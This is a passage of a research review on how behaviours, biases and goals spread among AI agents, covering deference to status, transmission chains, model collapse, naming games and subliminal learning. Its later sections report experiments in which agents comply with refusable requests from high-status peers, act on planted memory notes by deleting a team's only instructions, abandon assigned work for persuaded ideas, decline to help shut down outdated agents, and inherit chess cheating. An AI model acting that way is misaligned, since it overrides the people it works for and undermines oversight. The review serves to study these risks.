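Researchers also need to know how often agents would change their answers without seeing a peer's. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers to difficult questions when they reconsidered them without seeing any peer's answer. Of the answers that stayed the same in this control, 29% changed to a peer's answer once the agents saw their peers' responses. When at least one peer had the right answer, corrections outnumbered harmful changes.

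The paper also tested an intervention to reduce copying regardless of which answers were right. It suppressed good changes along with bad ones and did not detectably improve accuracy. Telling agents to be less deferential in general is therefore unlikely to be enough. They would need to be more selective, for example by giving more weight to a track record than to a title, as the three small models already did.

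### Do larger models defer less to status?

Vijjini and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less influenced by status. High status raised the success rate of persuasion by about six percentage points in their three smaller models, compared with 3.7 points in GPT-4.1, 2.5 in GPT-5 and 1.6 in Llama 3.1 70B. This is partly because the larger models were harder to persuade in general. The difference is less dramatic in relative terms, but it remains. High status made persuasion 24% to 35% more likely to succeed in the smaller models and 9% to 19% more likely in the larger ones.

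The researchers also had one agent ask another for something it should refuse. Agents complied more often when the requester had higher status, and the difference was no smaller in larger models. The largest increase was in GPT-4.1, whose compliance rate rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. Dominance may explain this better than prestige, because complying with a superior's request is more a matter of obedience than of learning.

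The results on style contradict the trend, since the larger Qwen model was more sensitive to claims of expertise. Size may make a model respond less to a bare title and more to sophisticated signs of competence, but two model sizes from one family are weak evidence for this. Most of the models in these experiments are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Teams that ignore their best member

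Agents can also defer too little. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss a problem for four rounds and then took a majority vote. In some tasks, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, the researchers created an expert by giving one agent all the relevant information. In others, the team members were different models, such as GPT-5 and versions of Claude, and the expert was whichever model did best on the problem.

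Teams did worse than their expert even when the researchers told them who it was. On five sets of exam-style questions, they fell short by 6% to 41% of the expert's score. The researchers had used an automatic method to find the prompts that best encouraged teams to rely on the expert, so the wording does not explain the shortfall.

To find out where the loss came from, Pappu and colleagues compared teams that had to identify the expert themselves with teams that already knew who it was. On the yacht task, knowing this helped only modestly, so most of the loss came from failing to use the expert. The transcripts show agents looking for a middle position between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams compromised more and did worse. The paper cites earlier research in which human teams reliably matched their expert once they knew who it was.

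The same habit protected teams from sabotage. When one member was told to make the team fail, performance hardly suffered, because the others diluted its contribution as they had the expert's. A team that learned to follow its best member would be more exposed if that member were wrong or malicious.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding a weaker agent to a small debate with a stronger one could make the outcome worse than if they had not talked.

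A single remark about experience decided every case in the simulated hospital, while teams with a named expert kept compromising. The difference may be that the agents in the teams had already committed themselves, because each gave its own opinion before the discussion began. In the hospital, the last two agents reviewed other agents' plans and had none of their own. The same was true of the deciding agents that Ko and colleagues studied.

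Other findings make this explanation plausible. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found that agents treat an answer differently depending on whether it is their own or a peer's. Batra and colleagues measured the effect by relabelling a peer's text as the agent's own earlier response. This alone roughly doubled the odds that Qwen would give the answer in that text, and nearly quadrupled them for Gemma. If prior commitment is the reason, a team might use its expert better by having the other members hear from the expert before they answer, but they would then have less protection against an expert who was wrong.

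### Telling an agent the truth about its peers

Few researchers have truthfully told an agent that its peer is a stronger model. In Ko et al.'s experiment, the difference in ability was real, but the deciding agent received no information about it. Mammen et al. and Batra et al. described their sources in detail, but the descriptions did not reflect any real difference in ability. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the related question of whether knowing a peer's identity changes the scores an agent gives.

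Pappu and colleagues come closest, because their agents received accurate information about which team member had the most expertise on a problem. But that information applied to one problem at a time, and the main measure was the team's score. An agent that knows its peer is generally more capable must judge for itself whether this is true for the question at hand.

The omission matters because such pairs are easy to create. A developer may have a cheap model consult an expensive one, or let agents see which model wrote each file. The cheap model could benefit greatly from the advice, but it might also accept the stronger model's mistakes, or its view of what the task is for. If many agents defer to the same model, its errors will reach all of them.

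An informative experiment would vary the peer's real ability and its description separately, so that a strong model was sometimes described as strong, sometimes as weak and sometimes not at all. It would include questions that only the learner could answer, for instance because only it had read a file or run a test. A learner with sound judgment would defer more to peers with greater real ability, but would not defer on those questions. If it followed the peer's description even on those questions, it would be deferring to status.

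## Content bias: the pull of the learner's own leanings

Even learners who ignore a demonstrator's rank and the size of the majority can copy unevenly because of content bias, which can affect both what they pass on and how they change it. For example, a person who hears two jokes may retell only the funnier one, and a person who hears a long joke may shorten it, often without noticing.

### Choosing a variant and reshaping it

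Choosing and reshaping have different effects on a population. Let p be the share of variant A, and let everyone else hold B. If learners who see both tend to choose A, its share follows the same rule as under success bias, with s now standing for the strength of the preference:

p′ = p + sp(1 − p)

If learners instead turn B into A with probability m as they pass it on, the rule is:

p′ = p + m(1 − p)

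The missing factor p matters most when A is rare. If s and m are both 0.1 and 1% of the population holds A, choosing raises A's share to 1.1% in one round, while reshaping raises it to almost 11%.

AI agents both choose what to pass on, as when one decides which of two reports to forward, and reshape it, as when one summarises a report. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites research in which language models preferred text written by language models to text written by people. Among agents that choose what to forward, this preference could help machine-written text displace human text of the same quality. But a chain of agents that each rewrite what they receive would also produce machine-written text, even if none of them preferred it.

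### What survives retelling among people

Psychologists study content bias with transmission chains, which work like the game of telephone. One person reads a text and writes down what they remember, the next person does the same with that version, and so on.

Social information survives well in these chains. In 2006 Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Robin Dunbar found that texts about relationships between people survived in more detail than texts about one person or the physical environment, whether or not the relationships were scandalous. Warnings of danger also tend to survive better than other information. Emotional content also has an advantage, especially when it is negative. In a 2017 experiment by Keely Bebbington and colleagues, negative events in a story survived better than positive ones, and participants also changed the story by giving ambiguous events a negative meaning.

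These experiments mostly measure what people notice and remember, because participants have to pass something on. Outside the laboratory, people also choose what to read and what to share. The review *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* finds that some biases act mainly on attention and memory and others mainly on the decision to share. It adds stereotypes and counterintuitive ideas to the list of favoured content, but warns that researchers need more consistent methods to draw clear conclusions.

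### Attraction and selection

In Dan Sperber's theory of cultural attraction, the changes people make as they reconstruct what they hear tend towards certain forms, called attractors. This could explain why a tale such as *Cinderella* stays recognisable although nobody retells it word for word.

Henrich and Boyd replied in 2002 that selection still matters when attraction is strong. Suppose beliefs about the moon lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and people's minds pull every belief strongly towards one end or the other. After a round or two, nearly everyone is close to 0 or 1. The population then behaves as if there were only two variants, and even a weak tendency to copy prestigious people can decide which one spreads.

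Nicolas Claidière and Sperber objected in 2007 that social influence need not favour a belief that is also an attractor. When it favours a different belief, the outcome depends on the relative strength of social influence and attraction, according to Acerbi and de Courson's summary of their result in *Weak content preferences stabilize culture*. For example, suppose retelling moves a belief a fifth of the way towards 0 in each round, and prestigious demonstrators move it a tenth of the way towards 1. The belief settles near one third, a value neither force favours on its own.

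The two sides were largely describing different situations. Reshaping can determine the outcome almost by itself when there is only one attractor. With several attractors, it determines which forms are possible, and selection can determine which of those prevail.

### Chains that return to the learners' prior

Reshaping can be powerful even when each learner copies very accurately. Consider a chain in which each learner hears one variant and passes on one. A learner who hears A produces B with probability u, and a learner who hears B produces A with probability v. If p is the chance that the current learner produces A, the chance for the next learner is:

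p′ = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v

This has the same form as the rule for the floors in the wiki data, so the probability moves towards v/(u + v) from any starting point. With u = 1% and v = 3%, the chain ends up producing A 75% of the time, although every learner copies correctly at least 97% of the time. The distance from 75% halves in about 17 steps. If both switching rates were a tenth as large, the chain would still approach 75%, but about ten times more slowly.

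In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a general version of this result for learners who reason about what they hear, using a model called iterated learning. Each learner starts with a prior, meaning how likely it considers each hypothesis before it has any evidence. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule using data from the previous learner, picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to those beliefs, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. If all the learners have the same prior, the proportion who hold each hypothesis approaches its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

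The core of the proof is short. Let P(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, and suppose that a learner holds each hypothesis with exactly that probability. The probability that this learner produces data d is then:

P(d) = Σ P(d | h)P(h)

This is also how likely every learner considers d in advance. The next learner hears d and adopts hypothesis h′ with probability P(h′ | d). Averaged over all possible data, its probability of adopting h′ is:

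Σ P(h′ | d)P(d) = P(h′)

So once the chain matches the prior, it continues to match it. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, it also approaches the prior from every starting point.

For example, suppose a language puts verbs either before objects (rule A) or after them (rule B), and learners consider A 75% likely in advance. Each learner hears one sentence, which follows the speaker's rule 90% of the time. A sentence that fits A raises the learner's confidence in A to 96%, and one that fits B lowers it to 25%. Learners then switch from A to B about 11% of the time and from B to A about 32% of the time, so the chance of A again settles at 75%. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that a learner adopts A is 32% after one step, 51% after two and nearly 75% after ten.

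The result changes if learners always adopt the more likely hypothesis. In the same example, they would adopt whichever rule fitted the sentence they heard. Each learner would have a 10% chance of switching from the speaker's rule to the other one, so the chain would settle at 50% for each rule and the prior would have no effect. But if 30% of sentences broke the speaker's rule, a learner who heard a sentence that fitted B would still consider A more likely, with a probability of 56%, so every learner would adopt A. The same mild leaning can therefore have no effect or fully determine the outcome, depending on how learners make decisions and how good their evidence is.

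In simulations, the amount of data that passes between generations affects what evolves. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* makes this point in response to the sceptical view that culture merely displays what is already in the learner's mind. An observer who saw only the final population could not work out how strong each learner's leaning was.

Experiments support the basic result. When Kalish and colleagues had each person in a chain learn a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers, the chains converged on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relationship they started from. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes chains in which people learned a small artificial language. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against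 it.

Simple neural networks can do the same. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes simulations in which networks learned the meanings of words such as "most" over 300 generations of ten networks each. The networks learned monotone meanings more easily. "At least three" is monotone because it remains true when the number increases, whereas "an even number of" is not. The meanings were random at first, and passing them from one generation to the next magnified this difference in ease of learning.

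### Weak preferences against strong social influence

Most learners see more than one demonstrator, so their leanings have to compete with majorities and prestige. Acerbi and de Courson modelled this competition. In one version, each learner observes three random demonstrators and always follows the majority, which is the strongest form of the three-demonstrator rule. Holders of B then switch to A with probability α, because they prefer it. A's share changes as follows:

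p′ = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) + α(1 − p)

Unless everyone already holds A, the share holding A stops changing only where 2p² − p + α = 0, which has no real solution if α is above 1/8. A preference that converts more than 12.5% of the remaining B holders in each round will therefore spread A through the whole population, even against the strongest possible conformity.

A weaker preference lets A take over only if A is already common enough. With α = 5%, A takes over if it starts above about 44% and otherwise settles near 6%. In this model, a slowly growing preference may have little visible effect for a long time, then cause a rapid change once it is strong enough for A to win from any starting share. Halving the strength of conformity halves this threshold. The leaning h in the opinion experiments with AI agents has a similar threshold, below which an opposing majority can persist.

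Prestige is a weaker obstacle in the model. Acerbi and de Courson let some individuals attract more copiers than others, without making them more likely to hold either variant. Prestige therefore favors neither variant, but it makes their shares fluctuate more because everyone copies from a smaller group of people. The preference for A always pushes toward A, so A eventually takes over, and does so faster when prestige is stronger.

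Two assumptions help to produce this result. First, content can lead individuals in the model to switch from B to A but never from A to B, so B cannot return once everyone holds A. Second, prestigious people are no more likely than others to hold B, so copying them doesn't consistently favor either variant. If they consistently held B, as a company's best-known agents might all use one method, copying them would steadily counteract the preference for A.

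Acerbi and de Courson also found that any preference, however weak, wins when variants lie on a continuous scale. But learners in that version of the model move towards the population's average. Learners who move towards popular values instead, as people did in the scatter plot experiment, might resist a weak preference.

### Language models in chains

In an early study of language models in transmission chains, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023) found content biases much like people's. The model favoured social, threat-related and negative information, as well as content that fitted gender stereotypes.

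Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured how texts change as they pass along chains of LLM agents. They gave 20 human-written texts to chains of 50 agents, using six models and three tasks: rephrasing the text, writing something inspired by it, or continuing it. Software scored each version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

To find an attractor, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicted a text's final score from its initial score:

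final = I + s × initial

If s is close to 0, all the texts end with nearly the same score, whatever score they started with. Perez and colleagues therefore defined the strength of the attractor as 1 − |s|. Its position is I/(1 − s), the score that the chain would leave unchanged. With I = 0.4 and s = 0.2, for example, the strength is 0.8 and the position is 0.5.

Attraction was strongest for toxicity, which almost always fell to near zero, and weakest for length. It was also stronger when the task gave the model more freedom. One starting text was an angry message in which a veteran called somebody an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". Fifty rephrasings by GPT-3.5 turned it into a stiff letter ending a friendship, while 50 continuations led to an affectionate farewell to someone who had died.

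A model's output after one step may not predict its output at the end of a chain. For one text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. This matters because developers usually test one response at a time.

More recent chains have used newer models and tracked more detailed content. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent texts through 100 successive instances of Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each instance had to share the important parts with the next agent. The researchers ran 100 chains for every text:

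| What they measured | At the start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and other details from a short news article | 26 | 8.8 |
| Length of the article in words | 195 | about 50 |
| Gap between the most and least assertive of ten texts, on a 10-point scale | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Viewpoints in a text about personal data | 3 | 0.9 |
| Versions of that text that acknowledged trade-offs | 100% | 59% |

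The instruction to share the important parts probably explains why the article shrank. The agents' leanings show more clearly in what they kept. The city's name survived in every chain, while hedged statements typically vanished after one step and quotations within three. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps.

The experiment on assertiveness gives clearer evidence of an attractor, because the texts approached the same level from both sides. All ten texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners, in wording that ranged from speculation to absolute certainty. Cautious versions became more confident and extreme ones became more moderate, until all were near 4.4 on the scale. People's retellings, by contrast, tend mainly to lose uncertainty. The chains also muted emotion, which human chains often favour. Language models may share some human content biases and lack or reverse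 others, but results from a single model cannot show which differences are general.

Chains can also alternate between words and pictures. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture, repeatedly. They ran 700 chains from 100 different prompts. One began with a prime minister studying documents about a peace deal and ended with a luxurious red room. The final images fell into 12 groups, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. The number of groups depends on the grouping method, but very different prompts led to similar images whichever method is used.

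### Model collapse as cultural evolution

In the chains above, the models' weights stay the same and only the text changes. Developers can also create a chain by training each new model on text from the one before. The resulting loss of variety and quality is known as model collapse.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, treated model collapse as a case of iterated learning. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the next model on them. They started each time from the same original model instead of continuing to train the latest one, so every learner had the same leanings before training on the passages, as in Griffiths and Kalish's proof.

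The text became more regular, much as human languages do in transmission chains. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%. Rare ones disappeared first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Likewise, the rarest quarter of sentence patterns retained 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31. They explain the pattern with a theory from human language experiments, which holds that learning favours simple, regular systems, but that without a need to communicate, the pressure for simplicity eventually destroys useful distinctions too.

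To test this explanation, they kept only the 70% of passages from which another model could best recover and use the information. Consistency was still 0.48 in the tenth generation. Keeping a random 70% made no clear difference, so choosing useful text limited the effect of reshaping in this experiment.

The chains may not have reached the model's prior. The chain that began with artificially regular text ended at a consistency of 0.33, close to the 0.31 for the one that began with natural text, as the theory predicts. But consistency was still falling in the last generations, so neither chain had clearly settled.

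### Groups whose choices differ from their members'

Agents in a chain each hear from only one predecessor. In a naming game, agents instead meet repeatedly in random pairs and each propose a name for the same thing. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) focuses on whether such a group's agreement on a name reflects reasoning, a shared leaning or chance.

Sometimes the members of a population agree from the start because they share a habit, without having influenced one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports naming games in which agents chose from a list of ten names. With five of the models, both agents gave the first name on the list in every one of the first 20 interactions.

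Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, shuffled the list of letters for each agent so that its order could not cause them to agree. Each group had 24 agents running on the same model. Agents gained points for giving the same letter as their partner, lost points otherwise, and could see their last five interactions. Groups running on three of the four models agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds. When the list contained the whole alphabet, they always chose "A", which individual agents already preferred.

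The results were more surprising when the agents initially had no preference between two letters. Without memory of earlier rounds, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose "M" over "Q" 50.8% of the time, a difference from 50% that chance could explain. But groups of these agents still tended to settle on "M".

The imbalance arose from how the agents responded to failure. Agents that failed with "M", switched to "Q" and failed again returned to "M" 85% of the time. Agents that failed first with "Q" and then with "M" returned to "Q" only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose "M" 56% of the time overall, and further rounds of coordination amplified this lead.

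Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can develop a bias that its members lack. This is true if we measure members only before they interact. But a single agent already favored "M" when given certain histories. A developer could have found this preference by testing one agent with those histories, although the number of possible histories grows quickly with memory length.

Another group of researchers objected that the models might know the naming game from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers answer that they wanted to study how such populations behave in a standard experiment, and that even initially unbiased agents chose some conventions more often than others. Familiarity with the game could explain why agents coordinate, but it less obviously explains why they would favour "M"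 over "Q".

A group's leaning also affects how easily outsiders can change its convention. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. Depending on the model and the convention, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to convert the rest. One model's groups abandoned the weaker letter without outside pressure.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended these experiments to 11 pairs of words and four models. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups. Groups could amplify their members' initial leaning, reverse it, or develop a leaning when their members had none. For example, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more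 tended to agree on "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", yet 63% of small groups settled on "African", and that share rose to 100% as the groups grew. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out as the group grows, until even a slight leaning decides the outcome. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

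Many of the words concern race, gender or sexuality, but the agents were only trying to match a partner's word, so their agreement on "African" is not evidence of how they would treat anyone.

### Shared weights and mixed populations

Agents that share weights tend to alter what they copy in the same direction, so their changes add up along a chain. In a mixed population, one model's changes may undo another's.

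In the two-variant chain, mixing models with opposite leanings could balance the variants. Suppose one model turns B into A 3% of the time and A into B 1% of the time, while another does the reverse. A chain of either model alone gives its favoured variant a share of 75%, while a chain that alternates between them settles at about 50%. The balance also depends on how often each model alters what it receives. If the first model doubled both of its switching rates, the share of its favoured variant would rise to about 58%.

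Experiments with real mixtures of models have given less clear-cut results. When Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the attractor was often between those of the two models, but not always. Hintze and colleagues tried 16 combinations of image and language models and still got groups of similar, generic pictures. Models from different developers learn from much of the same material, so they may share leanings even though their weights differ.

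Models may also have unequal influence. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, had mixed-model groups of 24 agents play a naming game with meaningless five-letter labels. Each agent's memory started out filled with a label unique to its model. At each step, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The prompt didn't mention a reward or a goal of agreement.

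In all seven model families, groups most often settled on the label of the strongest model. When 12 agents running on a larger model interacted with 12 running on a smaller one, they settled on the larger model's label 67% to 83% of the time. For three models of similar size from different families, the shares were 39%, 36% and 25%, fairly close to chance.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly each model repeats the most common label in its memory, which they call its assertion strength, w. It was not prestige bias, because agents could not tell who had said a label. The labels spread according to a version of the replicator equation in which a label grows faster if it is common and came from a model with a high w. With two labels, the first gains ground when its share exceeds w₂/(w₁ + w₂). In Google's Gemma 4 family, they estimated w at 3.44 for the largest model and 2.52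 for the smallest. Between those two, the larger model's label should tend to grow from any share above about 42%.

These labels had no meaning, so the experiment did not show what happens when models lean towards different content. If the same mechanism applies, adding a few weaker models to a population would do little to offset the leaning of a strong one. Given the word pair "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen and Phi agreed on "her", while those running on GPT-4o and Llama agreed on "his", although the individual agents had almost the same initial leanings. Flint and colleagues studied only groups with a single model. Mixing Qwen and Llama agents in different proportions would directly test whether their leanings cancel out or one model's choice prevails.

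## Whether goals spread or only behaviour

To show that a goal has spread, and not only a behaviour or a stated opinion, an experiment must rule out several simpler explanations of what the receiving agent does.

### A test for a transmitted goal

Suppose one agent wants a company to drop a supplier, and a second agent working alongside it then recommends a rival supplier. The second agent may have acquired the goal, or it may only have copied a single recommendation, complied with a colleague or seen no difference between the two suppliers.

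Three conditions help to distinguish the spread of a goal from the spread of behaviour alone. The receiver must pursue the outcome in new tasks, for example by adding a clause to a contract that makes the old supplier harder to use. It must continue after the source has gone, which rules out compliance under continuing pressure from the source. It must also tolerate some disadvantage, such as slower progress on its assigned work, because an indifferent agent may choose either option for a trivial reason. Researchers also need to test an identical agent that never met the source, as a control, because it might behave in the same way.

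It isn't always clear whether the source has gone. A goal that passes from one session to another may last only as long as the note that records it. If the note is part of the agent, as memories are part of a person, the agent can hold a goal through it. If the note is a message from the source, the source is still present. The strictest test would remove the note too, so only a change in the model's weights could preserve the goal.

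### Continuing a pattern

The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift in language-model agents suggests that agents can drift from their assigned goal without adopting another. In one test, researchers replaced an agent's earlier messages and tool calls with random strings. The more of these strings the context contained, the further the agent drifted from its goal. Random strings contain no goal to adopt, so the agent was probably continuing a pattern.

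*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models kept to their goals in the original version of a simulated stock-trading task, but often drifted from them when conditioned to by their context. At each step the agents chose between two options, one for each goal, so an agent repeating an option looked the same as one pursuing the goal that option served.

Continuation tests examine inherited behaviour directly. Researchers give a model a record in which an agent has already begun to misbehave, for instance by sabotaging research, and see whether the model continues, corrects or ignores the misbehaviour. A proposal from September 2026 would extend these tests to handover summaries, memory files, shared code, messages and web pages, and would measure how many handovers the misbehaviour can survive. Such tests could show which channels carry misbehaviour, but a model that continues it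 may not have inherited a goal. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that recent models often recognise inherited misaligned turns as not their own, so a model may refuse to continue partly for that reason.

Vaid's agents cheated more on a second problem in the same conversation but hardly passed this tendency to a fresh agent. This also fits the idea that they were following a pattern better than the idea that they were pursuing a goal.

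### Goals left in memory

In each of 20 scenarios, Das and colleagues gave an agent an unwanted goal. The agent could not yet act on the goal because it lacked a tool, permission or opportunity, but it could write to a memory. A second agent then received ordinary instructions, an unrelated task, the means to act and, from the first agent, only this memory. A run counted as a success if the first agent recorded the goal and the second took one specified action.

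In one scenario, the first agent regarded a folder of documents as a security risk. It could not see the folder or delete anything, so it left a note. The second agent, whose user had asked it to save some code changes, found and deleted the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

When the first agent's instructions stated the goal explicitly, 58% of runs succeeded. In another version, the instructions described only what the agent valued and how it tended to behave, without telling it to act on a goal or leave notes. In that version, 18% of runs succeeded across ten models, from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the first agent had neutral instructions, the second agent never took the action.

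The figure of 18% does not mean that values passed from one agent to another. The first agent worked out a goal from its values and recorded it. The second read the note and may have acquired neither the values nor the goal. The figure is also not an estimate of how often the behaviour would occur in normal use, because the researchers ran an automated search for instructions that produced it in each model and scenario.

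Some notes remained effective after 100 unrelated sessions. Das and colleagues placed up to that many sessions between the two agents, in ten combinations of model and scenario, and let the agents in them add to the memory but not delete from it. The memory grew substantially in eight combinations, and five of these still produced the action at close to the maximum rate after 100 sessions. The other three involved the most harmful goals in this test. In one, the agent in the eleventh session added a warning that the note was malicious. In another, the agent in the first session marked it as suspect, and in the third the note lost its effect as unrelated material accumulated around it.

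Goals also passed from weaker models to stronger ones. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol took the action in two of eight runs when it wrote the note itself, and in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote it. In most such cases, the stronger model almost always acted on a note that the researchers had planted. Its rate was therefore low on its own mainly because it seldom wrote the goal down, not because it rejected what it read. The countermeasures that Das and colleagues tested reduced propagation but did not stop it.

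This evidence meets only part of the test. The first agent had gone, though its note remained. The second agent had a new task, but only one preset action counted, so the runs cannot show whether it would have looked for another way to reach the same outcome. One result suggests it often wouldn't have. When the first agent had an explicit goal, the second attempted the action in 72% of runs with a suitable opportunity and 32% of runs without one. An agent that cared about the outcome would have little reason to try without a suitable opportunity, but one carrying out a written instruction might try anyway.

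A goal may persist without instructions from a researcher. Das and colleagues cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which misaligned goals persisted through an agent's summaries of its own work during a cybersecurity test.

### Goals that spread by persuasion

In the memory experiments, the second agent simply found a note. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents actively persuade one another to adopt. The topics included whale conservation, AI welfare, the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over people. An automated process had refined the first agent's instructions until the idea spread well.

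In one setting, six agents shared a programming project, and one of them promoted the idea. In a run with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that had started on ordinary programming tasks ended up writing software to interpret whale calls. They gave up assigned work to do this, which is a real sacrifice, but the promoter was still sending them messages.

A second setting had no promoter. Agents met in pairs and exchanged messages, then kept only their files. Those that had adopted the idea went on to meet new agents, and the chain continued for up to ten steps. The researchers also asked agents that had adopted an idea new questions. One that had adopted the AI-welfare idea was asked how to shut down a group of outdated agents smoothly, and it declined to advise because of what it had read in its files.

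Messages often kept spreading after their original idea had disappeared. A message about AI dominance merged with the agents' default instructions to be resourceful and direct. Another, about AI's dependence on American technology, turned into one about dependence on common computer hardware and software. Some versions kept most of their content over many steps, helped by instructions to copy text word for word.

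A simple model shows how an idea can spread without its goal. Suppose each carrier meets c agents and converts each with probability p, and a new carrier keeps the original goal with probability q. The number of carriers grows if cp is above 1, but the number that hold the original goal grows only if cpq is above 1. With c = 4, p = 0.3 and q = 0.8, cp is 1.2 and cpq is 0.96, so the idea spreads while the goal dies out. Someone who counted only carriers would wrongly conclude that the goal was spreading too.

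Resistance varied with the model and its situation. In the programming teams, AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. Idle agents were more susceptible, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

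Together, the two settings come closer to the full test than the memory experiments do, but neither meets it alone. The teams abandoned work while the promoter was still present, and the chain experiments mostly measured how agents answered questions after the promoter had gone. A stronger experiment would give ordinary tasks to agents from the end of a chain and measure how much performance they sacrificed for the idea.

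### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

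A short calculation shows why a common base model helps. Let w be the student's weights and w + d the teacher's, where d is a small change that gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and d is:

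d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

This is never negative, so training on the teacher's outputs does not push the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the two models start from different weights, d is no longer small and the argument fails.

Experiments mostly agree that a common base matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker when students learned from number sequences. The table gives their results for small models from the Pythia family:

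| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Typical (median) rise in the preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A common base did not consistently give an advantage when students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word. Those probabilities can include one for the animal's name even when the name is not in the text, so they give the student more direct information.

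Researchers have also disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that this was wrong, although LoRA did help when there was less data. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. With far more data, training all the weights also passed on the preference. Other ways of restraining training strengthened transfer too.

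Nief and colleagues also found that, in one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. The model's rate before training was 9%. A preference that nearly disappears without those instructions is unlikely to be a goal that an agent pursues across tasks.

More complex traits can also pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at chess against a program it could not beat honestly. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences and its probabilities for each number tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of non-cheating teachers. A separate attempt to pass letter-counting skill to a model with a different base had no effect.

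The chess students meet the strictest form of the second condition, because they cheated without access to the teacher or a note from it. But they cheated in the same game as the teacher, and the researchers did not test whether they would cheat elsewhere or give anything up to do so. Dubiński and colleagues chose narrow tasks like this partly because broader forms of misalignment, such as secret loyalty to a person or government, are hard to produce and measure reliably. It is still unknown whether those broader forms can pass between models in this way.

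### Goals that give their holders a reason to spread them

Tang and colleagues found that a model's abilities to pass on and to acquire a preference develop separately. Some versions of a model were better at passing on preferences than acquiring them, and others were the reverse. The spread of goals through notes and messages likewise depends on both the sender and the receiver.

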